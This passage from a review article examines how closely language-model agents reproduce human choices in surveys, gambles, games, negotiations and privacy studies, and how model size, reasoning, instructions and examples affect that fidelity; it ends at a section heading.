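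Both studies used only open models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their current models, so nobody outside the companies can run this comparison on the assistants that many researchers use.

### Where size and knowledge help

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that more capable models simulate people better. It combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from opinion surveys in Africa and Latin America to gambles and moral dilemmas. For each question, 45 models had to predict what share of a described group chose each option.

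The score compares a model's error with the error from assuming that every option is equally popular:

S = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of equal shares).

With two options, the error is the gap between the predicted and the true share. If 70% of sellers accept an offer, a prediction of equal shares is off by 20 points. A model that predicts 62% is off by 8 points and scores 60, while one that predicts 100% is off by 30 points and scores −50. Hu and colleagues actually divide by the average error of equal shares across the whole dataset, because on a question with evenly split answers that error is zero and the formula would divide by zero.

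Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.6. Most models scored under 20, and ten scored below zero.

Larger models did better in every family tested at several sizes, though longer reasoning brought no meaningful gain. Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, with each doubling in size adding about the same number of points. The individual scores suggest that gains may slow sooner than this trend implies. Among instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models, the score rose from −12.0 at 3 billion parameters to 23.8 at 32 billion, or about 10 points per doubling. It then rose to 27.6 at 72 billion, or about 3 points per doubling.

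Scores also correlated strongly with general knowledge, at 0.939 with results on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, but at only 0.48 with results on a test of advanced mathematics. Hu and colleagues conclude that simulating people depends more on broad knowledge than on specialised problem-solving. That is plausible, but both figures come from only eight models, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 0.69 to 0.99 for the exam and from −0.34 to 0.89 for mathematics. The link with general knowledge looks real, but the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

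Instruction training improved models' match with human answers on questions where people mostly agreed, but worsened it where people were most divided. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by *normalised entropy*, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when the answers split evenly. Across 13 pairs of models, instruction training raised the match by up to 40 points where people nearly all agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement increased, and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8.

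For a question with two options, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76% to 24%. The bicycle offer, with a split of 70% to 30%, would fall just inside the range where instruction training hurts. Strategic choices often divide people at least this evenly. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments that Affonso reviewed, about 37% of people cooperated and the rest defected.

These results seem to conflict with those of Binz and colleagues. For example, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B was the best predictor of people in Psych-201, but in the study by Hu and colleagues it scored 13.3, less than half the 27.6 of its instruction-trained version.

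Part of the conflict may come from how the researchers obtained predictions. Hu and colleagues took a base model's prediction from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, but had instruction-trained models write out percentages, such as 30% for A and 70% for B. Their checks showed that instruction-trained models predict much better when they write out percentages. Binz and colleagues used probabilities for both kinds of model.

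An assistant can correctly state that 30% of people wait, yet accept every time when it plays a seller itself. The results from Psych-201 are therefore more relevant to a researcher who runs a thousand agents and counts their choices, because that method depends on what the agents do. If the researcher can ask for the group's percentages directly, a large, knowledgeable assistant is probably better.

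The advantage of larger models may also be smaller for strategic behaviour. The top models predicted stated opinions better than choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. Even the best models did very badly on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others), and their predictions were often worse than assuming that equal shares of people chose each answer. None of the questions involved several rounds or a reply from another player.

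### Newer models on privacy and security

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including several versions of GPT-5. Its benchmark, SP-ABCBench, has 30 tests from 15 human studies. Four tests cover attitudes, such as how much people worry about data collection, and eleven cover behaviour, such as whether people reveal more on a casual website than on a formal one. The other 15 check whether related measures are correlated, for example whether agents who worry more about privacy also see more risk.

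The twelve models averaged between 50.4 and 63.6 out of 100. GPT-5 models averaged 59.9, slightly higher than the 57.0 for GPT-4.1 models. Within a generation, smaller models often scored higher than larger ones. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61.0, while GPT-4.1 came last with 50.4.

These averages are less informative than they look, because the behaviour score doesn't measure closeness to people. It depends on the ratio r between the agents' rates of some behaviour in two conditions, with the condition where people did it more on top. If r is above 1, the published formula is

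score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100),

with a maximum of 100. If r is below 1, the score is 50 × r. The size of the human effect doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. Suppose 70% of people reveal a secret on the casual site and 50% on the formal one:

| Agents who reveal it on the casual site | Agents who reveal it on the formal site | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50.0 |
| 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 53.7 |
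| 90% | 10% | 9 | 73.9 |
| 64% | 1% | 64 | 95.2 |

A perfect copy of the human result scores 53.7, barely more than agents who ignore the difference between the sites. Li and colleagues report scores above 95 for some behaviour tests under a prompt for bounded rationality. Such a score requires a ratio of at least 63 between the rates in the two conditions. Even if every agent shows the behaviour in the higher condition, fewer than 1.6% can show it in the lower one. Few experiments on people produce effects that large, so a score above 95 is more likely to indicate exaggeration than a good match.

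The scores for attitudes and for related measures do use the human figures. GPT-4.1 Nano scored highest on attitudes and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on related measures, and both are small, older models. Gemini 3.0 Flash, the newest Gemini in the test, scored highest only on behaviour, where a higher score may mean a larger exaggeration. The problem with the formula therefore doesn't undermine the conclusion that newer models aren't reliably better, but it may invalidate the ranking of the twelve models.

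### Reproducing published experiments

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, rebuilt 12 well-known experiments and ran ten models through each, with instructions ranging from none to a full life story. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, a later paper by largely the same team, uses the same benchmark but replaces one experiment and one model and revises the scoring. The two papers should therefore count as one body of evidence.

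The main score estimates the probability that the human data and the agents' data support the same conclusion. In its simplest form, if the human data make an effect likely with probability h, and the agents' data with probability a, the score is

h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a).

With h at 0.95 and a at 0.9, this gives 0.86. The best result in the later paper was 0.589, from GPT-5 Nano with a life story. Where the human study had found an effect, half the simulated results showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect.

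In a famous framing experiment, people preferred a sure option when researchers described the outcomes as gains, and a gamble when they described the same outcomes as losses. The language-model agents often chose the sure option in both cases.

Liu and colleagues conclude that expensive flagship models do no better than others. But most of the models they list are small or mid-priced, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, so the experiment hardly tests this. OpenAI's two open models, GPT OSS 20B and GPT OSS 120B, are better for comparing sizes because they belong to the same family. In both papers, the smaller one scored higher under three of the four kinds of instruction. The later paper also scores the size of effects separately, and the smaller model did better on that score under all four.

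In the first paper, a mixture of answers from all ten models scored about 0.26, among the worst results, but in the later paper a mixture agreed with the human findings at least as well as most single models did. If revising the benchmark can reverse a result like this, small differences in score are weak evidence that one model matches human behaviour better than another.

### Two models of similar size

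Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B behave very differently in games, although they are similar in size, have both had instruction training and came out within months of each other. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) tested both models, along with Mistral 7B, on 121 one-round games that more than 500 people had played at a festival in Barcelona.

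In every game, two players who cooperate get 10 points each and two who defect get 5 each. When only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T, and these two numbers vary between games. The researchers compared the share of cooperative choices in each game with the human share and with the equilibrium:

| Player | Correlation with people | Typical gap from people, in percentage points | Correlation with equilibrium |
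|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 18 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Equilibrium | 0.78 | 31 | |

Each gap in the table is the square root of the average squared difference that Cera Palatsi and colleagues report. Part of each gap is due to chance, because each model played each game only 20 times.

People's choices can differ from what theory predicts, for example in a game where S is 6 and T is 9. Cooperating earns 10 points instead of 9 if the other player cooperates, and 6 instead of 5 if the other player defects, so a player who wants points should always cooperate. But a player who cooperates with a defector gets 6 points while the defector gets 9, and some people care more about not falling behind than about their own total. People cooperated much more in games where S was at least as large as T. Llama's choices followed that pattern,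 while Qwen's stayed close to the theory.

Qwen played better than the other model by the theoretical standard but resembled people less. Since the two models are very similar in size and age, the difference probably comes from their training, but the study can't show which part of the training caused it.

Llama's match also depended heavily on the procedure. When the researchers asked for a one-word answer, Llama cooperated almost at random. The human pattern appeared only after they had it reason through set steps and used Qwen to discard answers with logical mistakes. They had also rewritten the instructions several times to correct misunderstandings. The answers from people at the festival were not filtered this way, so the human baseline includes their mistakes. The correlation of 0.89 therefore applies to the whole procedure, and a researcher who simply asks Llama 3.1 to choose shouldn't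 expect to reproduce it.

### Simulated users who know too much

At least one recent model still shows something like the excessive accuracy seen in 2023. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. The main comparison covers 1,777 conversations.

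Real users disputed 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The simulated users disputed 27.1% of both. The average hides a strong pattern, which appeared when another language model judged whether the chatbot's position was correct:

| What the chatbot did | Real users who disputed it | Simulated users who disputed it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
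| Endorsed the user's view, correctly | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's view, incorrectly | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users reacted mainly to whether the chatbot agreed with them, while the simulated users reacted mainly to whether it was right. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed with part of the argument. The real user repeated the claim, but the simulated user, which was supposed to believe it too, explained why the argument failed.

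The judge came from the same family as GPT-6 Luna, so the two may judge correctness in similar ways. When Huang had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 150 of the challenges instead, the simulated users still disputed twice as many incorrect ones as correct ones (50% against 25%). But the ratio for real users was now similar (27% against 14%), so the contrast between simulated and real users is less certain for challenges than it appears in the table.

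Among other recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol disputed 33.8% of challenges and 25.6% of endorsements. This difference was closer to that of real users, but the model disputed too much overall. Claude Opus 5.5 also disputed challenges more often than endorsements (43.4% and 23.6%), but its rate for challenges was about twice that of people. In the smaller sample of about 200 conversations that Huang used for the Claude models, the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 came nearest to real users' overall rate of disagreement. It disputed 13.5% of challenges and 7.1% of endorsements, compared with 21.2% and 9.4% for the real users in the same conversations.

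## What longer reasoning does to simulated behaviour

Reasoning before acting is the easiest difference between model generations to isolate, because many developers let users switch it on or off, or choose how much effort a model spends on it, while the rest of the model stays the same. More reasoning can make agents more human-like, even though people often decide quickly and by rules of thumb. In the Barcelona games, Llama 3.1 resembled people only when the researchers had it reason through set steps.

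### Predicting what groups will answer

Hu and colleagues varied how much models reasoned on their benchmark, which tests how well models predict the share of a group that picks each answer. They changed the effort setting of OpenAI's o4-mini, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and asked two other models to reason step by step.

| Model | Change | Score with less reasoning | Score with more |
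|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Low to high effort | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No reasoning to 4,000 tokens | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer to step-by-step prompt | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct answer to step-by-step prompt | 32.89 | 33.16 |

The average loss is about 0.3 points out of 100. On a question where people split 70% to 30%, even Claude's fall of 1.34 points would add only about 0.27 percentage points to the error in its predicted share.

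Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step prompting makes models think too rationally about questions that people answer by rules of thumb. That would explain a clear fall in scores better than it explains small changes in both directions. The 20 datasets include factual questions as well as gambles, so reasoning may help with some and hurt with others, but an overall average can't show this.

Claude's score fell more with reasoning than without it when Claude had to represent a specific group, such as people of one religion or income level, instead of the general population. On questions where such groups differ most, the drop was 4.6 points with reasoning and 3.1 points without it, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

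Reasoning may have a different effect on agents that have to make the choice themselves instead of estimating a group's percentages.

### Choosing between gambles

Gambles are a good test because theory gives a clear answer. The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of £100 has an expected value of £50, so someone who maximises expected value will prefer it to £40 for certain, though many people would take the £40.

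In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave models 9,831 such problems from an experiment in which at least 15 people answered each one. The models predicted what a participant would choose, either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how closely their predictions followed the share of people who chose each option, and how closely they followed expected value.

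| Model | Correlation with people, direct → step by step | Squared error against people, direct → step by step | Correlation with expected value, direct → step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.11 → 0.16 | 0.34 → 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.41 → 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.61 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.28 → 0.94 |

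With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would choose the option with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. Judging by the published figures, this correlation seems to be based on the majority's choice in each problem. If so, the majority chose the option with the higher expected value in about 74% of problems. The results were similar when the models made the choices themselves.

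Reasoning therefore made the models too rational, but it also raised their correlation with people in all four cases. Even so, the squared error rose in three of them. As with the bicycle offer, a model that always picks the more popular option can match the split in people's choices less closely than one that picks at random.

Reasoning removed the variety from the models' answers. In a check on 1,000 problems, the models gave the same answer every time they reasoned, so Liu and colleagues collected only one reasoned answer per problem. They averaged at least 15 direct answers for each model except GPT-4o, which gave only one, so its predictions were all-or-nothing with or without reasoning. For GPT-4o, reasoning improved both measures. Reasoning seems to have helped the models identify the more popular option, while the higher errors came from the loss of variety.

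Direct answers did not match people's choices especially well either. GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers fitted a mixture model in which it sometimes ignored the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational but closer to what people had chosen.

A second experiment helps to explain why overly rational agents can still seem lifelike. Participants saw somebody choose among bundles of sweets and judged how much each choice revealed about the person's tastes. Choosing one sweet over two others, for example, suggests a stronger liking for it than choosing it over one. People make such judgements as if others were almost perfectly rational, and so did the models. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.65 when it answered directly and 0.97 when it reasoned. Human judges like those in the housing experiment may therefore approve of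 a reasoning agent because it behaves as they expect people to, even if people actually behave differently.

### Newer models and the loss of variety

Later models show the same tendency to follow expected value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble worth up to 15% less or more on average. If the sure amount were £100, for example, the gamble could be an even chance of winning a prize of £170 to £230. Models with reasoning switched on moved much more sharply from refusing to accepting as the gamble became the better bet. This was true of Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off, so the difference doesn't come from comparing unrelated models. A sharper change shows that a model follows expected value more closely, which would be unusual in people.

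Reasoning can also make choices more consistent without making them more sensible. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how much four small models favoured an option because of its position in the list. Step-by-step reasoning increased this bias in three of them, and in Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. In Qwen 3 8B, the preference switched to the opposite position and became stronger. Reasoning had mixed effects on the models' willingness to take risks, but it generally made their choices more predictable. A simulated shopper could therefore reason at length and still consistently choose the first option listed.

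The length of a model's reasoning carries some information about people. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Gemini 3 wrote longer reasoning on questions that people disagreed about more, with a correlation of 0.50. But the spread of the models' answers did not match the spread of people's. Even a mixture of answers from all the models matched people less well than people matched each other. Longer reasoning also does not seem to correspond closely to human effort, since the highest correlation with people's response times was only 0.25.

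### Making better use of evidence

The game with four coloured buttons provides better evidence that reasoning can bring agents closer to people. Guiomar and colleagues compared eight models at low and high reasoning effort and split each player's shortfall from perfect play into two parts. The low-effort figures below are calculated from the improvements they report.

| Player | Success lost by choosing evidence badly | Success lost by misusing evidence |
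|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models, low effort | about 8.1 points | about 13.8 points |
| Models, high effort | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

More reasoning moved the models closer to people on both measures. On the second, however, the reasoning models made fewer mistakes with their evidence than people do.

Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a simple model of behaviour to each player. One number described the player's memory, from stubborn players who rely on early evidence to forgetful ones who rely on the latest, and another described how firmly the player acts on what the evidence favours. Reasoning generally moved both numbers towards the human range. In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then favoured A. OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B stayed with C at low reasoning effort, but switched to A after a short delay at high effort.

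An agent that reasons too little can therefore fail to resemble people because it doesn't take in what has happened. This matters in a housing queue, where a tenant should respond to what friends report about a flat. But the button game has a correct answer and no opponents, so it can't show how reasoning affects agents that have to settle a dispute.

### Three negotiations with an authority waiting

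In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), groups of five agents negotiate over a regulation, with one agent in each group playing the public authority. In the first negotiation, banks and other groups discuss limits on trading, and the industry is divided. The second is the same except that the industry is united. In the third, manufacturers, data centres, utilities and essential services argue over who should lose power first in an electricity emergency.

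Each negotiation lasts up to 15 turns. On each turn, one agent sees its private aims and red lines, along with the last five turns. It must support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave, and give a short reason. The prompt always states that the authority will decide any unresolved issues after the last turn.

Andric ran every negotiation 15 times per model under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent answers without private reflection. In the second, it keeps a short private ledger and rewrites it every turn to record its own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, its assessment of the opponents and the issues still open. In the third, the agent uses the developer's own reasoning mode without the ledger. GPT-4.1 has no such mode, so it took part only in the first two.

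A fixed rule classifies the outcome of each negotiation from its last ten turns. The outcome is a compromise if at least 30% of those turns are concessions and the concessions come from at least two agents. It is a consensus if at least 80% are concessions or support and no agent dissents in the final round. Otherwise the authority imposes a decision, unless an agent walks out, which never happened in the main experiment.

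Andric also measured how varied each negotiation was. If p is the share of turns that use a given action, the *normalised action entropy* is

H = −Σ p × log₂(p) / log₂(5),

where the sum runs over the actions used. It is 0 if every turn uses the same action and 1 if all five actions are equally common. Twelve counter-proposals and three concessions give about 0.31. Fifteen turns of unanimous support would score 0 as well, so low entropy alone doesn't mean deadlock. A second measure, the *concession arc*, records whether any agent first opposes or makes a counter-proposal and later concedes or offers support.

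The table shows how many of each model's 45 negotiations ended in compromise or consensus:

| Model | No reflection | Own reasoning | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

GPT-5.2 with its own reasoning made a counter-proposal on all 675 turns, and all 45 negotiations ended in an imposed decision. With the ledger, just over half of the negotiations ended in agreement, from 5 of 15 in the first scenario to 13 of 15 in the electricity emergency.

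DeepSeek's reasoning had a more visible effect. In the electricity talks, its action entropy was 0.54, as high as in many negotiations with the ledger. Fourteen of the 15 negotiations had a concession arc and no two followed the same sequence of actions, yet all 15 ended without agreement. Their 225 turns contained 41 expressions of support but only 8 concessions, and a single compromise needs at least 3 concessions in its last ten turns. A researcher who checked only for varied behaviour would have missed that every negotiation ended the same way.

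### Did reasoning cause the deadlock?

These results do not show that reasoning makes agents stubborn. Without any reflection, 179 of 180 negotiations had already ended in an imposed decision, so agreement could hardly fall further and the experiment could not have detected much harm from reasoning. It could have shown reasoning restoring agreement, but it did not. Where reasoning changed the talks, it made them more varied, as in DeepSeek's case.

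Researchers can test whether reasoning reduces cooperation only in games where agents cooperate without it. In the public-goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, for example, OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less than GPT-4o, but these are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

It is also uncertain whether the deadlock is unrealistic, because no people took part in Andric's negotiations. Andric instead treats a model as suspect if nearly all its negotiations end the same way, which would be implausible in any group of people. When all n negotiations end without agreement, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of deadlock is n / (n + 3.84). This is 0.80 for 15 negotiations and 0.97 for the 135 with reasoning.

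Andric compares this with human records. For example, American agencies that negotiate rules with the affected parties reach full consensus in about a third of cases. But those records cover many different disputes, while each set of 15 simulated negotiations repeats one dispute with small variations. Some disputes might end in deadlock almost every time, even with people. Giving groups of people the same briefs would show whether the simulated disputes are of this kind.

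Compromise isn't necessarily the realistic outcome either, and the rule for detecting it tolerates many refusals but requires concessions. Three concessions and seven refusals in the last ten turns count as a compromise if the concessions come from two agents. Seven expressions of support, three counter-proposals and no concessions count as a failure. Andric accepts that the ledger produces too much compromise to be realistic, and uses it only to show that agreement is possible under the rules.

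Agents might also hold out because they lose nothing if the authority decides, and have no numerical payoffs that would make a bad settlement better than none. In response, Andric ran the first negotiation with simple programs in place of language models. One program concedes on turn t with probability (t/15)^b, where b varies between agents from 0.5 to 3. With b at 1, the chance of a concession is a third on turn 5 and two-thirds on turn 10. Groups of these programs reached agreement in 14 of 15 negotiations. Programs that conceded only after another program had conceded never reached agreement, and neither did programs that always made counter-proposals.

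The programs show that conceding without waiting for others leads to agreement under these rules. They don't show that a person with the same aims would concede this way, because the programs never read the briefs. DeepSeek's agents may have behaved like the programs that wait for others, but they may also have judged, perhaps correctly, that the proposals crossed their red lines.

### How the ledger produced agreement

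Two of the ledger's five headings are about concessions, which might have been enough to prompt agents to make them. To test this, Andric removed the word "concession" and related words from the ledger but kept its structure. All ten negotiations with Gemini still ended in compromise. Agents given one of three other notebooks of the same length, for general notes, the process or planned messages, never reached agreement, and neither did agents given a blank space for private thoughts. The ledger's success therefore doesn't come from the word "concession" or from having more room to write.

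The renamed ledger may still lead agents to make concessions, because they still have to track who has conceded. An agent that has to write down what it has offered, and sees that it has offered nothing, might think it is expected to concede something.

Andric also gave Gemini's agents an automatic summary of who had softened their position and how many turns were left, and they made counter-proposals on all 225 turns. Andric concludes that agents must write the record themselves, but the summary also differed from the ledger in that it never included a concession, because no agent ever softened. A fairer test would be to give agents someone else's completed ledger and check whether reading it has the same effect as writing it.

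Most of these tests used only Gemini and the first negotiation, so the explanation may not hold for GPT-5.2, which agreed least often with the ledger. Researchers also can't infer from the ledger's success that people negotiate by keeping such records.

### The condition that GPT-5.2 could not complete

Andric also combined the ledger with the models' own reasoning in the first negotiation. GPT-5.2 reached agreement in 5 of 15 negotiations with the ledger alone but in none with both, as if reasoning had cancelled the ledger's effect.

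However, the answers were badly formatted. When the software can't find a valid action in an answer, it records the agent as opposing the proposal. This happened on 64% of GPT-5.2's turns, and all 15 negotiations had formatting errors. Andric attributes the result to these errors and does not present it as evidence that reasoning overrode the ledger.

DeepSeek's results suggest the opposite. About 81% of its turns in the combined condition were usable, and it still reached agreement in 12 of 15 negotiations, compared with 14 with the ledger alone. Gemini reached agreement in 7 of 15, but the software had to insert opposition on 21% of its turns.

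The main results are much less open to this objection. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and no ledger gave a valid answer on every turn. For the other models, Andric left out every negotiation with a faulty turn, which sometimes left very few. All 4 remaining Gemini negotiations and all 7 remaining DeepSeek ones in the first setting ended without agreement. Andric also tried replacing each faulty turn with a concession, the action most favourable to agreement. Even then, at most 3 of DeepSeek's 15 negotiations in any setting would have changed, and none of Gemini's or GPT-5.2's.

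Changing the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, didn't change Gemini's outcomes. At each of three temperatures, all ten negotiations ended without agreement in the first and third conditions, and all ten ended in compromise with the ledger. GPT-5.2 doesn't accept a temperature setting, so Andric couldn't repeat the check on it. DeepSeek reached no agreements in the main experiment, but it reached 2 in 45 negotiations when given more room to reason.

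None of these checks can make the combined condition usable for GPT-5.2, because excluding the faulty negotiations would leave nothing to analyse. Such failures can be misleading. In an earlier batch, a service fault made every GPT-5.2 turn in the electricity talks fail, and the software would have classified each negotiation as an imposed decision. Andric discarded the batch and ran it again.

### People's reasons and the reasons models write

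Reasoning might help a simulation more if it resembled the reasoning of the person represented. Pandey and Jajoo (2026) tested this in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*. They showed 94 women in India three sunscreens, priced at 499, 699 and 1,299 rupees, and asked them to rate how likely they were to buy each from 1 to 5 and explain why. A language model then sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence and suitability for daily use, and noted whether each counted for or against the product.

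The women's own reasons helped predict how likely they were to buy a product. A statistical model given information about the person and the product had an average error of 0.86 points. Adding the person's reasons reduced the error to 0.63. But the women gave their reasons after their ratings, so the reasons may partly restate or justify the ratings, and the improvement doesn't prove that they led to them.

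Pandey and Jajoo then asked a language model to guess each woman's reasons from her background and the product description, without seeing her answers. On 30 cases chosen for their difficulty, they put different sets of reasons into the same statistical model:

| Reasons supplied | Average error in predicted rating |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Shuffled from other answers | 1.85 |
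| Guessed by a language model | 2.28 |

Using the guessed reasons did more harm than using no reasons, or even the wrong person's reasons. The model identified about 63% of the reasons the women gave, but only 21% of the reasons it listed were ones they had given, so it must have listed roughly three times as many as they did.

Many of the extra reasons came from the product description. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin. A model is likely to count the same ingredients in the product's favour, because the advertisement presents them as a benefit. Simulated customers who reason this way will be too easily persuaded, and more reasoning may only lead them to repeat more of the advertisement.

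The study is small, comes from the company Kairosity and covers only one type of product. Its 30 hard cases probably make the model look worse than ordinary ones would. It also tested guessed reasons rather than the effect of switching on a reasoning mode. Still, an agent playing John could make the same mistake with a housing advertisement. It might list the lift and the high floor as advantages, while the real John turns the flat down because he doesn't believe the lift works.

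## Making capable models decide like ordinary people

A capable model might be able to predict how people will misjudge a task, much as a good maths teacher can often predict pupils' wrong answers from understanding the problem and having watched many pupils attempt it. If so, the reason newer agents resemble people less may be that researchers ask them to make choices themselves rather than predict what people would choose. An agent choosing for itself will tend to choose well, even if it could have predicted that most people would choose badly.

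Hu and colleagues found that larger models were better at estimating what share of a group picks each answer. But understanding a task isn't enough to predict the mistakes people make in it. When researchers had GPT-4o reason about which gambles people would choose, it nearly always predicted that they would take the option with the higher expected value. An agent also needs to know how people go wrong in the particular task, and researchers have tried to supply this knowledge through instructions, examples, equations and fixed steps of reasoning, and by training models on human choices.

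### Telling agents to be less rational

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent that people have limited attention and use rules of thumb. Li and colleagues added three paragraphs of this kind to the prompts in their privacy and security benchmark, telling agents that people make quick, intuitive judgements and value convenience as well as privacy.

Across four models, the average score rose by 2.55 points out of 100. Scores for behaviour rose by 3.05 points, but they increase with larger effects rather than closer matches. Scores for relationships between measures rose by 3.36 points, and scores for attitudes fell by 1.85.

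These changes are small. On a test that compares correlations, a gain of 3.36 points means the simulated correlation is about 0.017 closer to the human one. On an attitude test, a loss of 1.85 points means the average answer is about 0.04 standard deviations further from the human average.

Simulated answers about attitudes may have become less accurate because people describe themselves as more careful than they are. One question asks whether respondents are extremely motivated to keep their accounts safe. A simulated person who had answered 5 out of 5 answered 3 under the new prompt and mentioned convenience. The lower score may better reflect how people act, but it is further from what they say in surveys.

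The prompt also seems to have changed agents' explanations more than their choices. In a test about admitting to shoplifting, the number of agents out of 100 who mentioned a "benefit" rose from 13 to 61, while the number who declined to admit it rose only from 79 to 90.

Writing this kind of prompt takes no new human data, but the same prompt may not work elsewhere. Li and colleagues told agents that people normally go along with requests that feel clear and familiar, and hesitate over vague ones. That advice is close to what some of the experiments test, such as whether a promise of confidentiality makes people more willing to answer a survey. To simulate a housing queue, a researcher would need different advice and would already have to know which mistakes applicants make. The prompt also still had agents think step by step, which is an odd way to produce a quick judgement.

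### Showing agents what people did

In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) tested both instructions and examples in an auction. The agent is a seller who sets a minimum price from 0 to 100 in each of 60 rounds, knowing the number of bidders (1, 4, 7 or 10). If the highest bid reaches the minimum, the item sells for the minimum or the second-highest bid, whichever is greater. The human baseline came from 40 people.

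| Seller | Average minimum price | Variety of prices (entropy, in bits) | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 5.08 | |
| GPT-4o, no help | 16.1 | 1.43 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, told to avoid risk | 20.7 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, told to seek risk | 81.6 | 2.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, shown a person's first 30 rounds | 27.1 | 4.62 | 0.05 |

The distance is the largest gap between the two groups in the share of prices at or below any given level. A distance of 0.41 means that at some level, these shares differ by 41 percentage points. An entropy of 5.08 bits is equivalent to about 34 equally common prices, and 1.43 bits to fewer than three.

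Instructions about risk changed the models' behaviour too much. GPT-4o sellers told to seek risk set such high prices that they sold the item in only 8% of rounds, and their average profit fell from 33.0 to 5.8. Feng and colleagues also tested two Claude models, and all three models behaved less like people with either instruction than with none. The instructions did help in one respect. In three of four cases, they led the Claude models to raise their prices steadily with the number of bidders, as people do.

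Feng and colleagues describe the models' default behaviour as rational, but it was further from the best strategy than people's. If F(r) is the chance that a bidder values the item at less than r, and f(r) is the corresponding density, the best minimum price solves

r = (1 − F(r)) / f(r).

The number of bidders doesn't appear in this formula. For the two distributions in the experiment, it gives a minimum price of about 42 or 63. People set an average minimum of 27, while the models' averages were between 16 and 23. With only one bidder there is no second bid, so the item sells for the seller's minimum, which GPT-4o set at about 2. The models set steady, cautious prices, which can look rational even when they aren't profitable.

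Examples worked much better. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prices, profits and bids from one person's first 30 rounds and had it continue for the other 30. Its distance from human behaviour fell from 0.41 to 0.05. Like people, GPT-4o also tended to raise prices when there were more bidders, with a correlation of 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for people.

Shuffling the example rounds made almost no difference, so GPT-4o seems to have picked up which prices a person tended to set rather than how that person learned over time. A simple program that drew at random from the person's earlier prices could also score well on distance, although it would not capture the response to the number of bidders.

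Feng and colleagues conclude that the agents still varied too little from round to round. Their entropy figure measures variety among agents within a round, so the evidence about change over time comes mainly from individual cases, such as one in which a person suddenly changed strategy and the agent did not.

A second task, in which a seller decides how many newspapers to order before knowing the demand, gave similar results. But in both tasks, the examples came from the same people and the same task that the model was predicting. The method therefore uses half of the data from a human experiment to predict the other half. The study didn't test whether examples from the auction would help in the newspaper task.

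### Describing the error with an equation

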